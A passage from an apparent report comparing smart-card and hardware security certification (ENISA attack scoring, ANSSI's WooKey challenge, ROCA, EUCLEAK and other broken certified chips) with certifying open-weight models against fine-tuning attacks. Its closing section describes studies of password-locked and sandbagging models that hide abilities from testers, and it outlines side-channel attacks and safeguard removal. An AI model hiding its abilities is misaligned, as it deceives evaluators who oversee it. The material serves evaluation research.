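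Updating the list would help, but probably too slowly. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records four rounds of new or revised guidance in 2026. The April guidance recommends that laboratories evaluate physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions, but requires this only after 31 December. Vendors need some notice to change their products. The same notice period for a new fine-tuning attack would add nearly nine months to the delay that a fixed scope of accreditation already causes.

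The list of attacks would be more useful as a minimum. A tester would first run every listed attack, then spend a stated part of the budget on attacks it chooses itself, and report the two results separately. An accreditation body could check the first part with exams, comparisons between testers, and sample models, much as the CMVP does. For the second part, it would need a sample model that resists every listed attack but has a weakness the organizer knows how to exploit.

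## How Common Criteria laboratories are checked for attacking skill

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as bank cards, passport chips and payment terminals. At the lower levels, an evaluation resembles the conformance tests that laboratories run on cryptographic modules. At the higher levels, the laboratory must attack the product by any method it can think of, much as a tester of fine-tuning resistance must. Certifiers have therefore had to find ways to tell whether a laboratory is good at attacking products.

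### Who attacks and who decides

The developer of a product pays an evaluation laboratory, known officially as an ITSEF (information technology security evaluation facility), and supplies a "security target", a document that states what the product protects and against which threats. The laboratory studies the design, attacks the product and reports to a certification body, which reviews the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. In France, the certification body is part of the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which also licenses the laboratories.

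The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the first level, evaluators look for publicly known weaknesses and check whether they work on the product. From the second level they also examine the product's design, and from the third its source code or circuits. The search gets more thorough at each level, and the top levels assume a stronger attacker. Laws and regulations in Europe require AVA_VAN.5 for the software in the chips of identity documents, according to *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), a paper from the industry association Eurosmart. That level is meant to show that nobody can tamper with the software using state-of-the-art methods, skills and equipment.

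A laboratory can't show attacking skill by working through a fixed list of tests. To disturb a chip with a flash of light, for example, an evaluator must choose the width, energy and frequency of the beam, the spot on the chip and the moment to fire. There are too many combinations to try them all, and a bad choice can destroy the chip. Eurosmart (2019) contrasts such expert attacks with automated "push-button" tools, which laboratories usually use for low-level evaluations. The official European list of smart-card attacks, in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a minimum that every evaluation has to consider. ENISA warns that the list is not exhaustive and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks.

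### Putting a price on an attack

The Common Criteria measure a product's strength by its attack potential, a points score for the effort and resources the easiest successful attack would require. ENISA scores smart-card attacks on six factors.

| Factor | Range | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
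| Knowledge of the design | Public to known by only a few individuals | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Number of cards needed | Under 10 to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare or custom equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed to never leaving the developer | 0–9 | Not allowed |

Identification means working out the attack and demonstrating it once. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and the evaluator assumes that a different attacker does this by following the first attacker's instructions. If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores zero because the instructions can include the key. Fine-tuning attacks are similar because anyone can download a model whose safeguard somebody else has removed.

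ENISA defines a proficient attacker as one who can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings as a manual describes, and an expert as one who can build an attack from a newly published paper or invent one. It generally classes equipment costing up to €10,000 as standard and anything above €200,000 as bespoke. Special test samples include cards on which the evaluator can run any program or knows the secret key in advance. These samples save time, but a real attacker may not be able to get them, so the evaluator estimates the score with and without them and normally uses the lower figure.

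The total determines which level of vulnerability analysis the card can pass.

| Score of the cheapest successful attack | The card resists attackers whose potential is | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose an evaluator recovers the secret key of a bank card by measuring its power use. The developer then adds countermeasures, and the evaluator tries again. The ratings below are invented, but the points come from ENISA's tables.

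| Factor | Original card: identification | Original card: exploitation | Improved card: identification | Improved card: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Number of cards | Under 30: 1 | Under 10: 0 | Under 100: 2 | Under 10: 0 |
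| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Subtotal | 14 | 10 | 17 | 14 |

The attack required no special samples, so the original card scores 24 and the improved one scores 31, which just passes AVA_VAN.5. But if a second laboratory judged that an attacker could work out the attack in slightly less than a month, the identification score would drop by two points and the improved card would fail with 29.

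ENISA tries to stop a slow laboratory from making a card look strong. The score should reflect how difficult the attack would be for an outsider, which isn't necessarily how long the evaluator took. Evaluators often estimate the effort that exploitation would take instead of repeating the whole attack, and the developer may challenge their figures. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. These rules help settle the score of an attack the laboratory has found, but they don't help with an attack it missed. If the easiest attack would score 20 and the laboratory finds only one that scores 33, the card passes at the highest level.

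The score for an attack can also fall over time. The work of inventing a new kind of attack counts toward the score only until a date the certifiers set, after which they treat the attack as established. A card that barely reached 31 points might therefore fail a few years later against the same attack.

### Fifteen minutes with common tools

The TL-15 burglary rating for safes is more concrete. The buyer knows the safe should withstand common tools for 15 minutes and can compare that with how long a guard takes to arrive.

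A Common Criteria score covers more of what an attack requires but is harder to interpret. The attack on the improved bank card took over a month to work out and up to a month to repeat. An attack that experts developed in less than a week and repeated in less than a day could score the same 31 points if it required bespoke equipment both times and closely guarded design information the first time. A bank worried about well-funded criminals would want to know which of these attacks it faced, but couldn't learn this from the total.

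The two ratings also treat preparation differently. Identification points cover the work of discovering an attack, while TL-15 limits only the time spent breaking in. For open-weight models, the TL-15 approach has the advantage that a certifier could state the limits in familiar units, such as the number of training runs and the cost of computing. But both ratings depend on the attacker's skill.

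### Accreditation, licences and equipment

Common Criteria laboratories need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, which *ISO/IEC TS 23532-1:2021* (iTeh Standards, 2021) adapts to their work. For the most demanding evaluations, they also need approval for a technical domain. Europe has two of these domains, one for smart cards and similar devices and one for "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals and smart meters. According to a presentation at CARDIS (2012), a conference on smart-card research, a laboratory must first qualify for a domain and then stay at or close to the state of the art.

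For the second domain, ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) requires evaluators to understand circuits, compilers, operating systems, payment protocols and random number generators. They must also know the standard attacks and be able to combine them, adapt them for a particular device, and "in principle" develop new ideas for attacks.

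The rules on equipment are more specific. A laboratory must own most of the standard tools and have unlimited access to the specialized ones. The tools it must own range from oscilloscopes and signal generators to saws, syringes and a dental toolkit. If an attack needs bespoke chip equipment, the laboratory may, with the certification body's consent, subcontract the work to a smart-card laboratory. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of smart cards and similar devices* (2024), the equivalent document for smart cards, requires laboratories to have the necessary skills, equipment and methods on their own premises.

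Checking whether a laboratory's staff can develop new ideas is much harder than checking whether it owns an oscilloscope, and ENISA's list for hardware devices doesn't set a test or a pass mark for this ability. An assessor would learn even less from a fine-tuning tester's equipment, since almost anyone can rent the computers and download the software. A requirement that staff can adapt attacks to an unfamiliar safeguard would be worth copying, but only with some way to test whether they can.

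### Certifiers who know what other laboratories have found

Common Criteria certifiers get involved earlier than the government reviewers of cryptographic modules, who work mainly from finished reports. In a smart-card evaluation, ENISA requires the laboratory to agree with the certification body on which attacks to try. The certifier also helps decide whether the laboratory may use special test samples and for how long, and hears about any extra testing after a developer disputes a result.

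ENISA's guideline is that testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, and a laboratory that departs from this has to explain why. A minimum effort makes it harder for a laboratory to please the developer by giving up early, though it doesn't guarantee skill. A certifier of fine-tuning resistance could ask for minimum amounts of computing and expert time.

A certifier that oversees several laboratories can also notice when one of them omits an attack that the others use. An ordinary accreditation assessor, who visits for a few days every two years, has less opportunity to notice such an omission. Comparing laboratories doesn't help the certifier when none of them knows the attack.

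To spread knowledge more widely, European certifiers, laboratories and manufacturers maintain a shared catalogue of attacks through expert groups, including the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup. The public version only outlines each attack, so laboratories have to ask a certification body for detailed descriptions and scoring examples. Withholding these details makes them harder for criminals to get, but it also makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the catalogue's quality.

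Manufacturers have useful knowledge of their own chips and of the market for specialized equipment, but they benefit when the group rates an attack as difficult, because a higher score helps their products pass. Like testers who rely on the same toolkit, laboratories that learn from the same catalogue may all miss the same attacks.

### What the EU scheme changed

European countries used to recognize each other's Common Criteria certificates under an agreement called SOG-IS, whose expert groups wrote the documents on attack potential and laboratory skills. The EU has since made this system law as the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). ENISA publishes updated versions of the documents, which become legally binding once the European Commission adds them to the EUCC regulation. The current tables for smart cards have applied since 16 December 2025, according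 to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), a web page the agency keeps up to date.

National accreditation bodies now assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and requirements specific to the EUCC. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for the EUCC* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 17025 covers such a wide range of testing that it needs interpretation. Its current version applies to accreditations issued or reviewed after 8 July 2025. ENISA (2024) told a workshop for accreditation bodies that laboratories and certification bodies must also manage the competence of their staff in line with ISO/IEC 19896, which covers the knowledge, skills, experience and education of security evaluators. National cybersecurity authorities notify the Commission of the laboratories and certification bodies they consider competent.

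The scheme also puts certifiers under more scrutiny. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), presented at the same workshop, told assessors to look at how a certification body selects and approves its laboratories. The EUCC regulation requires bodies that issue certificates at its "high" assurance level to undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. This scrutiny should discourage countries from competing for business with lenient certifiers.

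### Ten laboratories and one encrypted drive

Besides checking documents and equipment, ANSSI sets its licensed laboratories a challenge every year, usually with separate tasks for hardware and software specialists. In 2019 it gave all ten laboratories licensed for its first-level scheme, the CSPN, the same device to attack. *Inter-CESTI*, an article that the agency and the laboratories wrote together, describes the challenge and its results (CESTI is the French term for ITSEF).

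ANSSI was considering a new CSPN domain for devices that combine hardware and software. The Common Criteria already had such a domain, but only some of the ten laboratories held a licence for it, and the others had no way to show that they could do the work. The agency therefore gave the software laboratories mostly hardware attacks, and the hardware laboratories more software than usual.

The target was WooKey, a USB device that encrypts the files on a memory card. The owner unlocks it with a smart card and two PINs. ANSSI had designed WooKey and published its source code and hardware plans. Each laboratory received a locked device, like the one an owner would use, and an open one with a working debugging port and reprogrammable smart cards. The laboratories could develop an attack on the open device and then try it on the locked one.

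The laboratories had 20 days to write a test plan and comment on the security target, according to ANSSI's *Inter-CESTI* (2020), the slides for a talk about the challenge. After another 20 days they learned which security functions to evaluate, and their reports were due 25 days later. ANSSI ruled out expensive methods such as lasers and stripping the chip. The article describes 15 lines of attack in detail and gives the time spent on several of them.

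| Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review the programs on the smart cards | About 20 person-days | No practical attack, but advice on strengthening the code |
| Recover encrypted keys from the chip's power use | 19 days, including 2.5 for the report | Worked on a purpose-built board; not completed on WooKey |
| Test the memory barriers between programs | 4 person-days | The barriers worked as specified |
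| Analyze the startup code | 4 days | Found ways to start outdated firmware by disturbing a single step |
| Detect radio signals from the screen's cable | 4 days | Detected key presses but did not recover a PIN |

The radio task shows how much a result can depend on the tester. The laboratory had no expertise in such attacks and spent a couple of days learning to use the equipment on an ordinary computer screen. It then picked up signals from WooKey when someone pressed a key, but had no tool for turning them into digits. It concluded that a complete attack would take more time, resources and knowledge than WooKey was supposed to withstand. That may well be right, but a specialist laboratory with its own decoding software might have got further in the same four days.

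Other attacks were more successful. One evaluator found a flaw in the protocol between the device and its smart card, automated the touch screen, and discovered the first PIN of a locked WooKey in 15 hours. Another sent the operating system many random requests and found a bug that let an ordinary program take full control. An evaluator also confirmed the startup weakness by briefly interrupting the power supply of a development board with the same chip, which made the board start the wrong firmware in 17 of 4,000 attempts.

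### The same component under different attacks

In two cases, different methods gave opposite results on the same part of WooKey. The first case involved the software that reads messages from the smart card. One evaluator used an automated tool to send it many malformed messages. The tool reached 70% of the code and found nothing. Another evaluator combined a crafted message with a brief power disturbance, which could make the software accept far more data than it had room for. On a development board running similar code, this gave the attacker control about once an hour. A spelling mistake in a configuration file had switched off a protection that would have made the attack much harder.

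The second case was the chip's readout protection, which stops outsiders from copying its memory. One team tried to weaken it with electromagnetic pulses. Their first campaign of 150,000 attempts had no success, and their second ended when the chip stopped working. By the rule of three, the first campaign shows with 95% confidence that a random attempt with that setup works less than once in 50,000 times. This is strong evidence about the setup but almost no evidence about the protection, which voltage disturbances weakened in 1.5% of attempts.

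The voltage attack had to weaken the protection and also get past a check in WooKey's startup code. It succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts and revealed 16 bytes of the firmware. The developers then changed the startup code to repeat the check between all the other steps. The evaluator analyzed the new version and found that the attack no longer worked, although the chip still had the weakness.

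### What ANSSI could and couldn't conclude

ANSSI reported that the laboratories found no direct way to reach the user's data. The practical attacks required a thief to take the device, alter or copy it, return it without the owner noticing, and usually steal it again. The agency concluded that all ten laboratories could attack efficiently outside their specialties, and that the results supported creating the new CSPN domain. It also found physical attacks with cheap equipment fairly easy, but warned that such equipment would not be enough for better-protected products such as bank cards.

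The challenge is good evidence that the laboratories could do unfamiliar work. ANSSI saw their test plans as well as their results, and its experts knew the device well enough to recognize a poor analysis. The exercise is a better test of skill than an exam or a list of equipment. A certifier could set a similar challenge for fine-tuning testers, using a model whose safeguard it had built itself.

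But the challenge couldn't produce a detection rate. The laboratories had different tasks and so no common score. A laboratory that found nothing might have missed a flaw or might have received a sound component. WooKey didn't come with a complete list of planted flaws, so ANSSI couldn't count the misses. The article presents the results that its authors considered most relevant and omits others, including the tests of the USB software, so readers can't work out how often the laboratories failed. It also doesn't say which laboratory carried out which attack.

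The conditions also favored the laboratories. They knew that their certifier was watching, and they had the source code, an open device and, if needed, technical help from the agency that designed the product. A commercial evaluation may offer less of this, and the customer usually hopes the attacks will fail.

WooKey's old firmware has several confirmed weaknesses, but the article explains how to find them, which makes the firmware less useful as a known-answer sample for the next laboratory that applies for a licence. An organizer who wants to reuse a difficult test item has to keep the successful attacks secret, although developers and other testers would learn more if they were published. ANSSI chose to publish, and WooKey's developers fixed many of the flaws.

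## Flaws found later in products that accredited laboratories had passed

ANSSI's challenge couldn't show how often laboratories miss flaws. Commercial products provide another kind of evidence, because outside researchers sometimes break one that a laboratory has passed. When that happens, the laboratory either missed the flaw or wasn't asked to look for it. In four well-known cases, the products were cards, chips or firmware built to protect secret keys.

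| Case | Certificates | What the attacker needed | How long the flaw lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, 2017 | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL5+ | A public key and up to $76 or $40,000 of computing, depending on key length | At least five years and several certifications |
| TPM-FAIL, 2019 (STMicroelectronics chip) | FIPS 140-2 level 2; Common Criteria EAL4+ | The timing of about 40,000 signatures, later 900 | Until a fix in September 2019 |
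| Minerva, 2019 | FIPS 140-2; Common Criteria EAL4+ | The timing of 2,100 signatures | About ten years after a 2009 certificate |
| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 | A few minutes with the opened device and about €10,000 of equipment | Over 14 years and about 80 evaluations |

EAL stands for evaluation assurance level, a package of Common Criteria requirements graded from 1 to 7. The plus sign means the developer added stricter requirements to the package.

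### ROCA: keys with a visible pattern

An RSA key pair depends on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can split that product into the two primes can work out the private key. In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organizations found that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut to generate the primes. Their paper *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues), published later that year, describes the resulting attack.

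The shortcut left a pattern in the public keys. Dividing a sound RSA key by 11 can leave any of ten remainders, all equally likely. Bernstein and Lange (2017) explain in *Reconstructing ROCA* that an Infineon key always left 1 or 10. Dividing it by 37 always left one of three remainders, out of 36 possible for a sound key. About one sound key in 60 would fit both patterns by chance, and checks with more small primes make a false match very unlikely. The same pattern revealed so much about the secret primes that an existing factoring method could find them.

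The attacker didn't need the device. According to *Public disclosure*, the announcement by Masaryk University's CRoCS laboratory, breaking a 1,024-bit key cost at most $76 in computing, and breaking a 2,048-bit key cost about $40,000. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Estonia, which had 750,000 affected identity cards, began blocking the keys on 3 November 2017.

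A laboratory could have found the pattern without special equipment. The researchers found it by studying the statistics of many keys exported from smart cards, without examining the chip or the library's code. The factoring method dates from the 1990s. In 2013, a team that included Bernstein used a similar method on keys from government smart cards that had a different fault, and whose makers also advertised security certifications.

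Infineon said that BSI, the German information security agency, had certified the shortcut and that nobody knew of a mathematical weakness in it. Ansper (2017) also notes, in slides about the Estonian cards, that such methods had no known weakness at the time of certification. Several of the attack's discoverers had published the uneven distribution of Infineon keys in August 2016 but found the attack only five months later. But once the discoverers announced that an attack existed, Bernstein and Lange worked out its main ideas within a day from limited details.

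Nemec and colleagues partly blame the points system used to rate attack potential, which rewards a developer for keeping a design hard to obtain. The key-generation method apparently never had a public review, so few mathematicians had a chance to object. Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI failed to request a justification for the method or accepted a flawed justification. They add that BSI apparently didn't answer a journalist's questions.

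### TPM-FAIL and Minerva: keys revealed by timing

In 2019, two groups recovered private keys by measuring how long certified devices took to sign data. The signing method, called ECDSA, uses a new secret number, the nonce, for every signature. Anyone who learns one nonce can compute the private key. A technique published in 2001 can also recover the key from a few bits of many nonces.

On the flawed devices, a nonce that began with several zeros took slightly less time to process. About one nonce in 32 begins with at least five zeros, so around 66 of 2,100 signatures will use one. The attacker can find the likely ones by picking the fastest signatures.

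*TPM-FAIL*, by Moghimi and colleagues, describes an attack on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store a computer's keys. The attack recovered a key from Intel's version after about 1,300 observations and from STMicroelectronics' chip after about 40,000. The Minerva researchers later improved the analysis and needed only about 900 signatures from the same data, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2021).

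The Common Criteria requirements for the STMicroelectronics chip explicitly included timing attacks. *TPM—Fail TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks*, as reproduced by Unangst (2019), concludes that even rigorous testing can miss attacks the evaluators specifically checked for. The security company Cryptography Research (2015) had warned in a presentation that "looking for a problem doesn't guarantee finding it", and that standardized reviews catch standardized attacks.

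The researchers told both manufacturers in February 2019, according to The Hacker News (2019). CIRCL's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2019-16863* (2019), lists STMicroelectronics devices from before 12 September 2019 as affected. For chips that would not receive the new firmware, STMicroelectronics suggested replacing each key after a fixed number of signatures, so that an attacker could never collect enough of them.

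In *Minerva*, Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues (2020) found a similar leak in the Athena IDProtect smart card and in five software libraries. The project's website, CRoCS's *Minerva*, traces the card's flaw to a set of cryptographic functions made by the chipmaker Atmel and certified under Common Criteria in 2009.

The card's chip also had a FIPS 140-2 certificate, but the researchers point out, in a passage quoted by Böck, that this standard didn't require protection against such leaks. A FIPS laboratory could therefore have passed the chip without making a mistake. Whether the Common Criteria laboratory made one depends on what protection the security target specified for that signing function.

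### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations of the same weakness

The longest-lived flaw of the four was also in Infineon's software. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time taken by one step of the company's ECDSA calculation depended on the nonce. Infineon had disguised the nonce with a random mask, but the mask was too small. Roche estimates that the vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024, plus nearly 30 shorter reviews of updated products. TPMs were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5.

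Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. The attacker must open the case, record the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes and analyze them. The analysis took Roche about a day. He used an additional €30,000 oscilloscope for the YubiKey but was confident that the cheaper equipment would have been enough.

Developing the attack took him two years, with long breaks. He worked first on a cheap smart card with a similar chip because it let him choose the secret keys, much as ANSSI's open WooKey helped the laboratories. He found no weakness in the main part of the calculation, but then noticed that a later step varied in length, which surprised him in such a sensitive operation.

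An evaluation laboratory would have had the source code and could have seen the same variation. But Roche knew of no earlier attack on this version of the algorithm, and a 2020 paper he cites describes it as generally considered safe. ENISA's guideline of about three person-months for a new chip also leaves little time to pursue a lead that may not yield an attack.

Roche informed Infineon, BSI and ANSSI in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. The company offered him a patched TPM to check. He declined because he couldn't verify the change properly without the source code, and left the job to the evaluation laboratory.

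heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI issued new certificates for three TPMs with patched software and was still analyzing other products. BSI (2024) describes one of these updates as "optimizations and bugfixes", without mentioning the attack. The certificate is dated 2 October, a month after Roche published. Most of the affected chips already in use can't be updated. German identity documents escaped because they don't combine Infineon's chips with its cryptographic library, a BSI spokesperson said in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

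### Which misses count against a laboratory

The four cases have different causes, and only some of them suggest that a laboratory lacked skill.

| Cause | Closest example | Does it count against the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw was outside the certified scope | Minerva, under FIPS 140-2 | No, the requirements were too narrow |
| Nobody had published the attack | EUCLEAK | Partly, because the uneven timing was visible |
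| The laboratory missed a known kind of attack that it had to consider | TPM-FAIL, under Common Criteria | Yes |
| The certifier accepted a weak argument or an incomplete report | Possibly ROCA | Yes, but also against the certifier |

ROCA is the hardest case to classify. The factoring method was old and the pattern was easy to detect, but somebody had to connect the two. A laboratory with a good mathematician might have asked why the primes came from such a small set, but one that only checked whether the software followed its specification would have had no reason to make the connection.

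Even with TPM-FAIL, outsiders can't tell why the laboratory missed the flaw, because the public certification documents only summarize its work. The laboratory may have skipped the timing test, taken too few measurements or misread the results, and each would need a different remedy. Svenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, complains that users "do not know what was tested". Svenda, who helped discover ROCA, credits evaluation laboratories with great knowledge and specialized equipment, but thinks they lack time and face a conflict between a tough analysis and keeping the vendor as a customer. He adds that certifiers do no direct testing. If he is right, a more skilled laboratory with the same budget and customers might have missed some of the same flaws.

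A scheme could learn more by investigating every failure and publishing the cause. Suppose someone breaks an open-weight model that was certified as resistant to fine-tuning. If the attack was abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning, the tester did nothing wrong, but the certifier should widen the scope. If a published fine-tuning method worked at a learning rate the tester never tried, the tester's search was too narrow. The records that ISO/IEC 17025 requires should be enough to tell these cases apart.

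### Certificates with a date and an attack level

Certifiers have a reasonable defense against some of this criticism. In its report on one of the patched TPMs, BSI (2024) explains that a certificate confirms the security of one specific version of the product on the date of certification. Because attacks improve, BSI recommends regular reassessment, for instance every year, and limits the certificate to five years. In the TPM-FAIL research, for example, better analysis soon reduced the number of signatures needed for the attack from about 40,000 to 900.

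This defense is strongest for a product that nobody has examined since it was certified. It is weaker for EUCLEAK, because the laboratories had about 80 chances to re-examine the code. It is also weak for TPM-FAIL, because the mathematics behind that attack had been public for 18 years.

Certifiers can also point out that a certificate covers attacks only up to a stated attack potential. EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive equipment and considerable skill, but a rough calculation with ENISA's points suggests that it still falls within that limit. Even with the maximum development time, an expert in both phases, specialized equipment and up to a week to repeat the attack, the total is only 26, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. The attack earns no points for inside knowledge or restricted samples because Roche had neither. An official rating might differ, and 26 would still be enough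 for the TPMs at AVA_VAN.4.

An expiry date would help less with open-weight models. Estonia could block the weak keys in its identity cards, but an attack published six months after a model's release would work on every copy already downloaded.

### Ciber: a laboratory that failed its assessment

Accreditors sometimes find problems at a laboratory before outsiders find a flaw in a product it passed. In July 2006, the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) began an interim accreditation program for laboratories that tested voting machines, because NVLAP wouldn't have its list of recommended laboratories ready until 2007. One applicant was Ciber, which had already tested most of the country's electronic voting systems.

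According to *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007), federal officials assessing Ciber found that it wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it had carried out all the required tests. They temporarily barred it from approving new machines. The EAC told Ciber to stop relying on test plans suggested by the manufacturers and to set up quality reviews of all its tests and reports. A follow-up assessment in December 2006 found significant improvements but several remaining nonconformities.

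In June 2007, the EAC ended Ciber's application, officially because the company had failed to report a change in key staff. Ciber then applied through the permanent program. NVLAP assessors visited in December 2007, and NVLAP lists Ciber's accreditation as valid from 19 May 2008. The EAC later accredited Ciber as its fifth laboratory, according to Scoop's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*.

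The case shows that an assessment can have consequences even for the largest laboratory in a field. A laboratory that can't show it ran the required tests gives buyers no reason to trust its verdicts, however skilled its staff. The assessors found poor procedures and missing records, but they didn't measure how many faults Ciber had overlooked. The assessment also came late, after Ciber's tests had helped put machines into polling stations across the country.

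### Why the cases don't give a miss rate

It is tempting to conclude from ROCA and EUCLEAK that evaluation laboratories are poor at finding flaws. To calculate a detection rate, though, one needs three numbers:

detection rate = flaws caught / (flaws caught + flaws missed and found later + flaws missed and still unknown).

Only the middle number in the denominator is public. Laboratories normally report the flaws they catch to the developer in confidence, and the developer fixes them before the product reaches the market. The table uses invented figures to show how much this matters.

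| Flaws caught | Missed and found later | Missed and still unknown | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | 4 | 0 | 99% |
| 396 | 4 | 95 | 80% |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 75% |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

A reader who knows only about the four famous failures can't tell an excellent laboratory from one that misses half of all flaws. Certifiers could provide some of the missing information by publishing how many flaws laboratories find before certification. They would also need to say how serious the flaws were, or a laboratory could improve its figures by reporting trivial ones.

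Researchers' choices distort the other numbers, because researchers tend to pick popular products and publish their successes more often than their failures. Roche thought he had closed his project for good in the summer of 2023, but he returned to it in early 2024. If he had not, Infineon's record would have looked clean for longer.

Jancar's *Minerva* is unusual because it also lists the products in which it found no leak. It reports leaks in five of 13 software libraries and one of four families of smart cards. These aren't random samples, but they give a better idea of how common the leaks are than a list of broken products would. Outside researchers can miss flaws too. One of the cards without a detected leak used Infineon's SLE78, the chip family that Roche broke four years later by attacking a different step.

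The most systematic attempt to connect certificates with known flaws is the sec-certs project, run by several of the ROCA and Minerva researchers. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) note that it is hard to tell which certified products a new vulnerability affects, because the information is scattered through unstructured documents. According to Matyas (2024), the project's software automatically processes the public documents, matches products with the US government's vulnerability database and maps which certificates depend on others. Ukrop (2025) reported that there were 6,446 Common Criteria certificates by October 2025.

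This makes the count of flaws found later more complete, and can help users discover that their product contains a vulnerable component. The count still leaves out flaws that laboratories caught in private and flaws that nobody has found yet. Dividing the number of known flaws by the number of certificates wouldn't give the rate at which laboratories miss flaws, because one flaw can affect dozens of certificates and a certificate can cover a product that never had a serious flaw.

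If the 80 evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw had been independent, each with just a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been under 2%. That would suggest the laboratories had almost no ability to find this kind of flaw. But the evaluations covered related chips with versions of the same library, and the laboratories shared a catalogue of attacks. BSI also allows a new evaluation to reuse results from an earlier one, as it did for the patched TPM. The 80 evaluations may therefore have included only a few fresh attempts to attack the vulnerable step.

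## Experiments that have measured the skill of AI testers

Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws remain in the chips that evaluation laboratories have passed. AI researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide a skill or habit they chose, letting someone look for it, and comparing the result with what they put in. Most of these experiments compare methods, though a few test teams of people. Government institutes have also run the same tests on the same model to see whether their results agree.

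### Skills locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied whether fine-tuning could bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't show. They built password-locked models, which answer well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The password reveals how capable the model really is. The researchers then fine-tuned the model without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back. One way to express the result is

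share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

For example, if a model solves 10% of problems without the password and 50% with it, an attack that raises the score without the password to 40% has recovered three quarters of the hidden ability.

The best attacks needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

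Other attacks did much worse on the same models. Training on examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning without examples, rewarding only the model's own correct answers. Its success depended on how good the model's initial attempts were. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so poor that its attempts rarely included a correct solution to reward. A tester that had only reinforcement learning, or only the weaker model's examples, would have underestimated the locked model's ability.

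Greenblatt and colleagues ran all the attacks themselves, so the experiment measures attack methods rather than differences between testers. They acknowledge that the results also depend on how well the model is locked, and they didn't try to protect the lock against fine-tuning. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward. Unlocking an ordinary password-locked model is therefore weak evidence that a tester could break a safeguard designed to resist fine-tuning, though failing to unlock one would suggest that the tester lacks skill.

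### Methods that work on one model and fail on another

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organization FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic later compared more methods on two harder targets, models called Cedar and Oak (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Both models hid their abilities by "sandbagging", or performing below their true level. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, but Oak only on hacking exercises.

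| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many different prompts | Smaller gains than on some harmless models | Modest gains |
| Fine-tuning on one correct example of the same task | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Fine-tuning on an example of a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost no gain on the hacking exercises |
| Fine-tuning the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
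| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, unreliable gains | Small, unreliable gains |

Fine-tuning on a different task appeared to work well on Cedar but to be nearly useless on Oak, which shows why a tester needs more than one target. Training against refusals had also recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, but Taylor and colleagues saw no significant gain from it, even when they tried further settings after the experiment.

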